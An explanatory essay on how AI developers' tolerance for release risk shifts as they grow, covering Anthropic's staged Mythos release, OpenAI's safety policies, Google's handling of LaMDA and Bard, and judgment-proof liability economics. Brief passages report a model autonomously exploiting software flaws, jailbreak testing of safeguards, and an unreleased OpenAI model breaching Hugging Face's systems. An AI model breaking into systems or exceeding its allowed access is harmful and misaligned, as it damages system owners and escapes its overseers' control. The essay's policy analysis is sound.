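# How AI developers' tolerance for release risk changes as they grow from startup to large incumbent

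## What does risk tolerance mean for a company that releases AI models?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. When a developer finishes a model, it has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what restrictions. Release risk is the chance and size of the harm from releasing the model, whether to the developer or to others. For instance, a model might help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, or give a bank's customers bad advice for months before anyone notices.

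Some developers are startups, meaning young, privately held companies with few products and little revenue relative to the money they have raised. Others are incumbents, meaning established companies with large revenue, many customers and usually publicly traded shares. A successful startup gradually comes to resemble an incumbent, and it is not obvious how this changes its tolerance for release risk. The larger company has more to lose by releasing a bad model, since it has customers who can leave and assets that a court can award to victims. But it also has more to lose by waiting, because a month's delay costs more when monthly sales are larger. Google kept its chatbots in-house in 2022 while smaller companies released theirs, and OpenAI, by then very large, shelved a planned model in September 2026 after disappointing safety tests. In both cases the company's size seems to have made it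 more cautious, though there are other possible explanations for each.

### One release, from testing to general availability

Releasing an AI model involves a series of decisions. Anthropic's handling of its Claude Mythos models in 2026 is an unusually well-documented example.

Early signs in training suggested that the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, would be very capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and test results, the company held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had done so. At that stage, Anthropic was worried about damage to its own systems. Staff got access on 24 February. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic gave it to a small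 group of partners who maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, and did not release it to the public. By June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the group had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200.

Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to the public on 9 June, less than three months after it had judged existing safeguards inadequate, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This was a newer model, which Anthropic released in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, went to vetted users. Claude Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model.

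Widening access in steps is called staged release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compares Anthropic's case with that of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI at first held back in 2019. OpenAI acted on a general unease about what the model might do, whereas Anthropic could point to particular break-ins that its model made possible.

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 is about as clear a case as an outsider can see of a company knowingly accepting a risk. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explains that it wanted to release Fable quickly "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". This made the product worse, because most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, went to a weaker model. Anthropic also knew the safeguards were imperfect. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique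 that defeats the safeguards across the board, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic released the model anyway because it believed that complete prevention was probably impossible and that it could catch slow, costly attacks.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, executives who also answer for revenue decide whether to accept a release's risks before the board makes any decision. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, internal experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, are normally told afterwards. They must approve in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*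 says that an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes that committee as supposedly able to halt a release.

AI developers can intervene well before the public sees a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a company can slow or restrict any of these stages. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the first time OpenAI paused aspects of development over safety. Release is also partly reversible when the model runs on the developer's own servers. For example, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then restored it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the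 model work, cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

### Tolerance, exposure and perceived risk

In older industries, regulators often set risk tolerance as a number. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the example of American aviation, where the authorities allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They want similar limits for AI, such as a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. When they wrote, no AI developer had set such a figure. Developers set their tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they chose, and hardly anyone outside the companies could tell what it was.

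A company's risk tolerance is how much release risk it will knowingly accept for a given expected gain. Its exposure is the assets, sales, customers and legal standing it stands to lose if a release goes wrong. Greater exposure may well lower tolerance, but two companies with the same amount at stake can still choose differently because their managers differ in ambition or nerve. Tolerance and exposure both differ from the ability to absorb a loss. A billion-dollar loss would bankrupt many startups, while Google could pay it and keep operating, even if Google had far more at stake in total.

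Risk tolerance also differs from perceived risk. Managers act on their estimates of danger, which can be poor. Anthropic conceded in the Mythos card that the model scored near the ceiling on many of the company's most objective tests, which left it relying on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions. It had also found oversights late in the process that put it at risk of underestimating the model. A developer that releases a dangerous model believing it is safe has misjudged the risk, which tells us little about its tolerance.

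The danger posed by a company's models also changes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own policy. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it did. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The policy already required safeguards during development for any model at that level, and no earlier model had reached it. OpenAI therefore became more careful in August without necessarily becoming less tolerant of risk. Between 2023 and 2026, the company grew and its product became more dangerous, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two on its behavior.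 Nearly every before-and-after comparison in the field has this problem.

All of these concepts describe risk from the company's side. Outside harm is damage borne by people other than the company and its owners, and the company need not count it unless law or reputation forces it to. This harm could be large. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic defines catastrophic risk to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of financial damage, and most of that harm would fall on outsiders. A developer may still choose to care about outsiders, as Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do, but that choice would come from its values or governance, because its own exposure alone would not lead to it.

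### When waiting pays

A simple rule ties these ideas together. Suppose a company can release now or spend a few more months on tests and safeguards. Let *p₀* be the probability of a serious failure if it releases now, *p₁* the lower probability if it waits, *L* the loss the company would bear from such a failure, and *C* the cost of the delay in lost sales, lost customers and continuing expenses. The company should wait if

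(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L* > *C*.

If waiting cuts the probability of failure from 3% to 1%, and a failure would cost a young company $500 million, then waiting saves an expected 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million. The delay would cost $6 million, so the company should wait.

Suppose the company grows until a failure would cost it ten times as much, $5 billion, while the model and the tests stay the same. The expected saving from waiting rises to $100 million. If the cost of delay has also risen tenfold, to $60 million, the company still waits. If it has risen twentyfold, to $120 million, because a rival is about to take the company's largest customers, the company should release. Dividing both sides of the rule by *L* shows that the company waits only if waiting lowers the probability of failure by more than *C*/*L*. That threshold was 1.2 percentage points for the small company and is 2.4 points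 for the large one in the twentyfold case. Growth therefore strengthens the case for waiting only if it raises the potential loss proportionally faster than the cost of delay.

Outside harm can reverse the answer. If the failure would also do $2 billion of damage to other people for which the company would never pay, waiting saves $140 million in expected losses overall, more than the $120 million that delay costs. The company still releases, since $40 million of that saving belongs to someone else. (A full social accounting would also count what users lose by waiting, and would ignore sales that merely move to a rival.)

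The rule is a baseline that counts a dollar of expected loss the same as a dollar lost to delay, but managers may weigh them differently. Some will fear a disaster more than its expected cost warrants, and others will take big risks to catch up with a competitor.

Growth changes at least four things that feed into this calculation:

- Organisation. More staff can mean better testing, and also more layers between the person who spots a problem and the person who decides.
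- Revenue. It raises the loss from a failure and the cost of delay together.
- Ownership. New shareholders may want different things from the founders, and may have other investments to cushion a loss.
- Reputation. A trusted name is an asset that a bad release can damage, though a company can also damage it by falling behind.

### What outsiders can observe

Nobody outside a developer sees its estimates of *p₀*, *L* or *C*. Researchers and journalists have to rely on indirect evidence, all of which can mislead: how long the company tests, which models it withholds, what thresholds it publishes, and how it changes its policies.

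Testing time is the most intuitive measure of risk tolerance, and probably the weakest. The Decoder describes OpenAI's plan to keep pace with frequent model updates by using automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. With automation, a shorter test period might involve more testing than before. Campos and colleagues recommend doing much of the work, such as modelling the risks and choosing safeguards, before training ends, which would shorten the visible interval between a finished model and its release. But a company in a hurry would also have a shorter interval.

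Withholding a model may not show that a company has a low tolerance for risk, because companies drop AI systems for many reasons. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) draws on academic and industry writing, a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners to sort these reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, objections from people affected, technical difficulties, organisational politics, lack of resources, and law. The paper covers AI systems in general, and frontier models may differ, but the Fable launch shows the same ambiguity. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when it had enough computing capacity. Someone who saw only the narrower access could easily have mistaken a lack of capacity for caution.

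Published thresholds come from safety frameworks, also called frontier safety policies. In these, a company typically names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests for it, and promises particular safeguards once a model has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve covered safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and procedures for updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Some frameworks contain a relative-risk clause, which lets the developer relax safeguards, or proceed, if rivals' models already pose similar risk.

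A threshold specifies when a company will act, but not how much danger it will accept afterwards. OpenAI's policy forbids deploying a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", so the company's risk tolerance depends on what it counts as "sufficiently". California law requires a "large frontier developer", a category defined partly by revenue, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Growth alone can therefore lead a company to adopt a safety policy without any change in its attitude to risk. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements.

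A company can also do more or less than its written policy requires. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, though it said its policy did not require it to. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a critical post on an online forum, argues that the company failed to publish an analysis of the same model's risks when its policy required one.

Of the evidence about a company's risk tolerance, policy changes are the easiest to put a date on and perhaps the hardest to interpret. In April 2025 OpenAI cut its four risk levels to two, dropping "Low" and "Medium". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, acknowledges that the lower levels no longer affected any decision, but expresses regret at losing a scale that helped readers think about how dangerous each model was. Reactions gathered by Fortune (2025) ranged from the critic Gary Marcus, who saw competitive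 pressure eroding OpenAI's promises, to Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who found it useful that companies shared their thinking at all. In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the policy again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gave as context that models were reaching the policy's highest thresholds and that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A developer might rewrite its rules at this point because the old ones, mostly written in 2023, fit the new dangers badly, or because they had finally begun to constrain it. The announcement is compatible with both explanations, and a better test is how OpenAI treats the next model that would have crossed a threshold under the old rules.

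## Why did Google hold back chatbots that smaller companies released?

Google had a working general-purpose chatbot nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but repeatedly declined to let the public use it freely. After ChatGPT became popular, Google launched a chatbot within four months. Google's size and technology changed little in that time, so the reversal is better evidence than most about why it had held back.

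### Meena and LaMDA

The chatbot, first called Meena, began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) introduced it on Google's research blog. Crowd workers had judged whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The best version of Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people, and scored well ahead of other chatbots. Google offered no public demonstration because it was difficult to make the model safe and unbiased.

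Meena's developers wanted at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI gave GPT-2 in 2019. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, told the Wall Street Journal that Google's leaders refused because Meena fell short of the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Fox Business republished the Journal's article as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Google had adopted the principles in 2018, after employees objected to its work for the American military. Some staff also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler.

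Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. The team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer tried to get it into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users. Google ran experiments but would not open them to the public. In May 2021 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed a conference two pre-recorded conversations, in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Pichai later asked the two researchers to stay, without promising a release. They left and founded a startup, Character.AI, in November 2021.

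Google came close to releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he published his conversations with LaMDA and called it sentient, says the company dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy internally. In August, Google let outsiders try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only in a few structured scenarios.

Google already had a way to take more risk in some products than in others. Its LaMDA chatbot system generated several replies, scored each for safety with a classifier, and discarded those below a threshold. *LaMDA* (2022) proposed studying whether different applications should have different thresholds, depending on their risks and benefits. A chatbot that pretends to be the dwarf planet Pluto presumably needs a lower safety threshold than one that answers medical questions.

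About a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. According to CNBC's account, carried by Newsio (2022), Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would hurt it more, because people have to trust its answers. Billions of people used Google's search engine, while ChatGPT had just passed a million users. Dean said that Google faced much more "reputational risk" and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". He was worried about models that invent an answer when they lack one, such as that elephants lay the largest eggs. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that the executives also feared a chatbot's errors would reduce trust in Google's other products.

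OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could tell the public that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important, but Google could hardly say the same about search.

Dean was speaking to employees who thought Google had fallen behind, and it was more comfortable to attribute that to responsibility than to slowness. But his account is consistent with Google's earlier decision, in 2020, not to release its chatbot Meena on safety grounds, when no rival's success had yet given it a need for excuses.

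### The code red

Google's leaders changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's release. According to a January 2023 New York Times report, largely reprinted by Deccan Herald, a review council of senior executives, including Dean and the chief legal officer, met less than two weeks after the release. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came back to review the AI strategy. A slide presentation seen by the Times included plans to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Insiders called the situation a "code red", although Pichai later denied having declared one. The LaMDA team was told to put a response to ChatGPT ahead of its other projects, according to a memo seen by CNBC for *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors*.

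According to the New York Times, the slides also described plans to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept in releasing AI. Google would create a fast track, the "Green Lane", for approving generative AI, and let development teams conduct some of their own safety reviews. Altman responded on Twitter that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

Google lowered its standards more for some products than for others. For the search demonstration, it prioritized accuracy, safety and removing misinformation. For other products, it would try only to reduce toxic or false output, for instance by blocking certain words, rather than prevent it. The LaMDA researchers had suggested roughly this approach a year earlier.

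Google scored each product's readiness in several categories, according to a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). In December 2022, Jen Gennai, the head of AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the AI principles that some products might not need to reach 99% on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, and that 80 or 85% might be enough. Products still needed to score 100% on child safety.

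One employee who tested the new chatbot, Bard, called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February an employee asked colleagues not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March, according to Bloomberg's sources, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation by her own reviewers, who had concluded that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Bard opened to the public on 21 March 2023.

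ChatGPT raised Google's expected gain from releasing a chatbot, because each month of waiting now let OpenAI win over more of Google's users. In the rule for when to wait, this greatly increased *C*, the cost of delay. Google's behaviour would therefore have changed even if its attitude to risk had stayed the same, though Bloomberg's report that it had "changed its appetite for risk" may also be right.

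ChatGPT probably also reduced *L*, the loss from a failure, because a mistake does less damage to a company's reputation when users expect less. Millions of people had now used a chatbot that made things up, and many of them liked it. Jack Krawczyk, who ran Bard, said Google had been waiting for a signal that users were ready and had begun to see it that autumn (Kahn, 2023, *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*). Employees told Bloomberg that leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of anything labelled an "experiment".

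Google may have reversed course quickly partly because its safeguards had little formal force. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, some cloud products and a few sensitive areas. Much of Google's earlier caution therefore depended on what its executives wanted, and reviewers could not stop them when they changed their minds.

### Was Google protecting its search revenue?

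Google may also have waited for years because chatbots that answer questions directly could reduce clicks on its adverts. Search brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, mostly from advertisers who paid when people clicked on their links. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told Grant and Metz of the New York Times that people who always got a perfect answer from Google would have no reason to click on its adverts. On this view, a more accurate chatbot would have put more of Google's revenue at risk.

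The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer would, because part of what the innovation earns only replaces money the monopolist already earned. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a search company makes $10 billion a year and would make $12 billion if it moved its users to a chatbot, a gain of $2 billion. A startup with no search engine could launch the same chatbot, take some of the search company's users and gain $5 billion. If launching costs either company $3 billion a year, including expected losses from the chatbot's mistakes, only the startup should launch. Both companies face the same expected losses and weigh them in the same way, though an outsider might well conclude that the search company was more cautious.

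Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied to Arrow in 1982, in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*. Arrow's monopolist keeps its $10 billion if it does nothing, but a company facing a likely entrant can't count on that. Suppose the startup's arrival would cut the search company's profit to $4 billion. If getting the chatbot first would keep the startup out, the search company would earn $12 billion instead of $4 billion, so it would give up as much as $8 billion a year to do so. The startup would give up at most $5 billion. The incumbent can outbid the entrant whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined (here $12 billion against $9 billion), which is usually the case because competitors undercut each other.

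In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the winner gets a patent and can exclude the loser. Google could not have excluded OpenAI by releasing LaMDA in 2021, so it had much less reason to hurry than the model implies. Google also did not know when a serious rival would appear. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that this kind of uncertainty can restore Arrow's result, at least for major innovations. The incumbent puts in less effort than the challenger because it keeps earning its old profits until a rival appears.

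After the startup launches, the search company's profit falls to $4 billion. If releasing its own chatbot would bring profit back up to $8 billion, the company would gain $4 billion, more than the $3 billion cost. So it launches, even though neither its risk tolerance nor the chatbot's quality has changed.

Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) focuses more on how managers allocate people and money. Christensen studied makers of computer disk drives, several of which lost their markets to newcomers selling smaller drives. The established companies often had prototypes of the smaller drives. But their best customers built larger computers and wanted more storage, so managers assigned engineers to that. Newcomers sold the small drives to makers of desktop computers, improved them, and eventually won over the established companies' customers too.

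Commentators often treat these theories as one. In TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, invokes Christensen but makes Arrow's argument that Google does not want to give people answers that save them from clicking around the web. The theories imply different behaviour before and after a rival enters.

| Explanation | Before a rival enters | After a rival enters |
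|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Wait until the product meets the standard that users expect | Keep waiting, unless the rival's errors lower that standard |
| Replacement effect (Arrow) | Wait, even if the product is good | Launch, because the old profits are shrinking anyway |
| Pre-emption (Gilbert and Newbery) | Launch first, if that would keep the rival out | Too late to pre-empt; launch only if competing pays |
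| Innovator's dilemma (Christensen) | Develop the technology, but starve the product of staff and money | Respond late, and often badly |

Pre-emption fits the evidence least well, since Google had the technology first and did not use it. The replacement effect correctly predicts both the wait and the reversal, but it does not explain some of Google's refusals as well. Meena's developers asked Google to give outside researchers access, and Google refused even though this would have taken practically nothing from search advertising. At an event in New York in November 2022, Google showed journalists systems that turned text into images and video, which it had not released freely either, although generating images does not stop people from clicking on search adverts.

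The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Google executives feared for both the company's reputation and its search advertising. These motives are hard to separate completely, because Google's reputation is a large part of what brings people to its search engine. The best way to tell them apart would be to see whether Google held back a chatbot that was accurate although bad for advertising, but nobody had an accurate chatbot in 2022.

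Christensen's account also seems partly right. Brin said in December 2025 that Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting after it published the transformer design in 2017, and that it was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things, as Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reports. He evidently thought Google was guilty of both neglect and caution. Another former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, engineers found it so hard to get access to Google's best models that they often tried out ideas on other companies' models. Pichai was more forgiving. NDTV reported in October 2025 that he said Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway, but that it was not yet good enough for people to accept from Google.

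However, Google recovered much better than Christensen's disk-drive makers. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote that Google's profits, data and computing infrastructure gave it resources that OpenAI lacked. An incumbent that has the resources to catch up loses less by waiting, and Google's leaders may have known this in 2021.

Fear for its reputation seems to explain Google's early refusals better than concern about advertising does, while competition explains when it changed course. Protecting search probably mattered too, mainly as a reason not to hurry. The threat of competition alone was enough to change Google's behaviour, since Kahn found that its share of the search market had risen slightly by July 2023, to 93.1%.

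Google was still willing to take more risk in 2024, when it put AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, where errors could most damage its reputation and where it had the most advertising to lose. It reportedly showed fewer summaries after some gave embarrassing answers, according to Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024). But the head of search, Liz Reid, told staff that Google would not hold the features back because of occasional problems, according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*.

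### Two large companies that released early

Size alone does not explain Google's caution, because Meta and Microsoft were also large and did not hold back. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had over 80,000 employees in 2022. That August it released a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, with a warning that it might say offensive things. The chatbot was soon making racist statements, as Washington Examiner's *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient* noted. On 15 November, two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and meant to summarise research and write encyclopaedia articles.

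Users quickly got Galactica to produce fluent nonsense, including an article about bears in space and citations of papers that did not exist. Scientists complained that its false answers looked authoritative. Meta took the demonstration down after three days, though researchers could still get the model. Galactica did not compete with Facebook's advertising, so the replacement effect gave Meta no reason to hold it back. People also did not rely on Facebook for scientific facts, so Meta had less of that kind of trust to lose. Still, Meta's quick retreat suggests that it had failed to expect a bad reception rather than knowingly accepted one.

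The reputational explanation fits Microsoft less well. Microsoft was about as large as Google and had already been embarrassed by the failure of its chatbot Tay. In 2022, its ethicists and other employees warned that the planned technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking, according to New York Times reporting quoted in apicciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*. Microsoft still announced a chatbot built into its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, and admitted users from a waiting list. Within days the chatbot was producing hostile messages, and in one long conversation it declared its love for a journalist. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of chats.

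Very little of Microsoft's huge revenue came from search, and Bing had never had more than about 3% of the market. If chatbots destroyed the search business, Google would bear nearly all of the loss, and if Bing's chatbot won even a few percentage points from Google, Microsoft would gain a lot. Microsoft had also been worried about its position for years. In a 2019 email, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that competitors' progress in AI had made him "very, very worried" (Confino, 2024). In March 2023 another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote to colleagues that worrying about things they could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". A company that believes it is behind may accept risks that the leader would refuse, because managers judge success against performance targets, known as aspiration levels.

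The size of the business that a release endangers seems to matter more than the size of the company. Microsoft's later conduct is consistent with this. In June 2024, it delayed the broad release of Recall, a Windows feature that saves images of what users do on their computers, over privacy and security concerns. Microsoft had far more customers to upset with Windows than with Bing. But the delay came after a public outcry, so it is weak evidence that Microsoft was careful from the start.

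### Character.AI

While Google waited, De Freitas and Shazeer released the kind of product they had wanted it to release. Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022 and drew many teenage users, let people talk to simulated characters, from Socrates to invented friends and lovers. Shazeer later said that large companies faced too much "brand risk" to ever launch anything fun.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. That August, Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their colleagues back to Google. Much of the money went to the startup's investors. Google did not buy the company, so it did not take over the chatbot service. In October Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia,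 sued Character.AI, its founders and Google.

Google argued that it had never designed or managed Character.AI's product, but in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go forward, including those against Google. Other families also sued. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

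Some of the release risk seems to have moved from Google to the startup. Google's refusals kept LaMDA from the public, but the people who knew how to build it left and launched something similar at a company with a smaller reputation to protect and far less money to pay victims. A company that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes is called judgment-proof, and the threat of damages deters it too little. The families could also sue Google, but only because it had kept links with the startup and then paid for its technology. Otherwise, they might have had only the startup and its founders to sue.

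The public would not necessarily have been safer if Google had released LaMDA in 2021. Google would probably have tested it more thoroughly and could have paid any damages, but through Assistant it might have exposed hundreds of millions of people to a technology that nobody yet understood well. Google would also probably not have built a service around simulated romance for teenagers, which carries different dangers from an assistant that gives wrong answers. Shazeer might have left anyway, and Google had little power to stop its chatbot's inventors from releasing another one, because California, where both companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor.

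## Does a company with more assets to lose take fewer risks?

A standard argument in economics is that small companies take more risk than large ones because they are more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm they cause. Evidence from oil drilling and other hazardous industries broadly supports this for harms of ordinary size. The theory applies less well to AI because the largest developers may also lose the most by delaying a release, and because the worst harms could exceed any company's assets.

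### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), worked out how a shortage of assets affects care. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, *H* the harm from an accident, and *y* the company's assets. Society does best if the company minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*. But a company that cares only about expected cost, and has to pay for any harm it causes, minimises

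*x* + *p*(*x*) × (the smaller of *H* and *y*).

A company with fewer assets gains less from preventing an accident. In Shavell's model, companies with more assets therefore take more care, and those with very few assets take none.

Suppose an AI developer can release a model now or spend $20 million to test it for another month, which would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. Waiting would reduce society's expected loss by $100 million. A company worth $200 million can lose at most $200 million, so waiting reduces its own expected loss by only $2 million, and it releases the model. A company worth $1 trillion could have to pay for the whole harm, so it saves the full $100 million by waiting, and it waits. In this example, waiting makes financial sense for companies worth more than $2 billion. Growth beyond $10 billion doesn't increase the expected savings, because the company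 can already pay for the whole harm.

This assumes that a month's delay costs every company the same. Suppose instead that it costs 0.5% of what the company is worth.

| Company's worth | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Decision if delay costs $20 million | Decision if delay costs 0.5% of worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2 million | Release | Wait (delay costs $1 million) |
| $10 billion | $100 million | Wait | Wait (delay costs $50 million) |
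| $1 trillion | $100 million | Wait | Release (delay costs $5 billion) |

If the cost of delay is proportional to a company's worth, the smallest company waits and the largest releases. Size makes no difference up to $10 billion, because the loss and the cost of delay grow together. Above that, only the cost of delay keeps growing, and every company worth more than $20 billion releases. If delay cost 10% of a company's worth, all three would release.

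Even the trillion-dollar company would be judgment-proof if the model could do $10 trillion of damage. It would count only $10 billion of the $100 billion in expected harm that waiting would prevent. That would still easily justify a $20 million delay, but if waiting cost $20 billion, the company would release the model even though society would lose heavily on average.

The example also assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and Shavell found that this gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. If a court would regard the extra month of testing as reasonable care, a company that waits escapes liability instead of just halving the chance of it. It therefore waits if 2% of its assets exceeds the $20 million cost, which is true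 if it is worth more than $1 billion, half the earlier threshold. The drawback is that a careful company has no financial reason to ask whether it should release such a model at all. Shavell's example was an electricity company with $100 million of assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

Economists have disputed whether companies with few assets take less care. T. Randolph Beard argued in 1990 that they might take too much, because victims could seize any money not spent on safety after an accident. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, replied that such a company would pay its spare cash out to shareholders rather than leave it for victims. AI startups generally keep their investors' money to spend on computing, so Beard's argument may apply to them. The effect is probably small, though, because if the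 chance of a ruinous accident is 2%, a dollar spent on safety still effectively costs the company about 98 cents.

The answer also depends on what counts as an asset. Van ’t Veld and his co-authors use the company's market value, which includes the profits investors expect, because shareholders will pay any claim smaller than that value to keep the company. By this measure, an AI startup with modest revenue but a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars has much to lose. But a disaster could destroy most of that valuation before a court awarded any damages. The owners would still have a reason to prevent the disaster, since they would bear the loss, but little would be left to compensate the victims.

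### Evidence from hazardous industries

If liability deters small companies less than large ones, tougher liability should shift dangerous work to small companies. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested this by studying the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980. Changes in the law in the early 1970s had made it easier for workers to claim for diseases caused by their jobs. Ringleb and Wiggins measured how dangerous an industry was by how often its workers were exposed to known or suspected carcinogens. More small firms entered the more dangerous industries, and Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to companies' efforts to avoid liability. They argued that large companies were handing their most hazardous tasks to small ones.

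The notorious Kepone case fits this pattern. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted its production of the pesticide to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and emissions sometimes stopped traffic outside. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was by then worth $32, according to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999).

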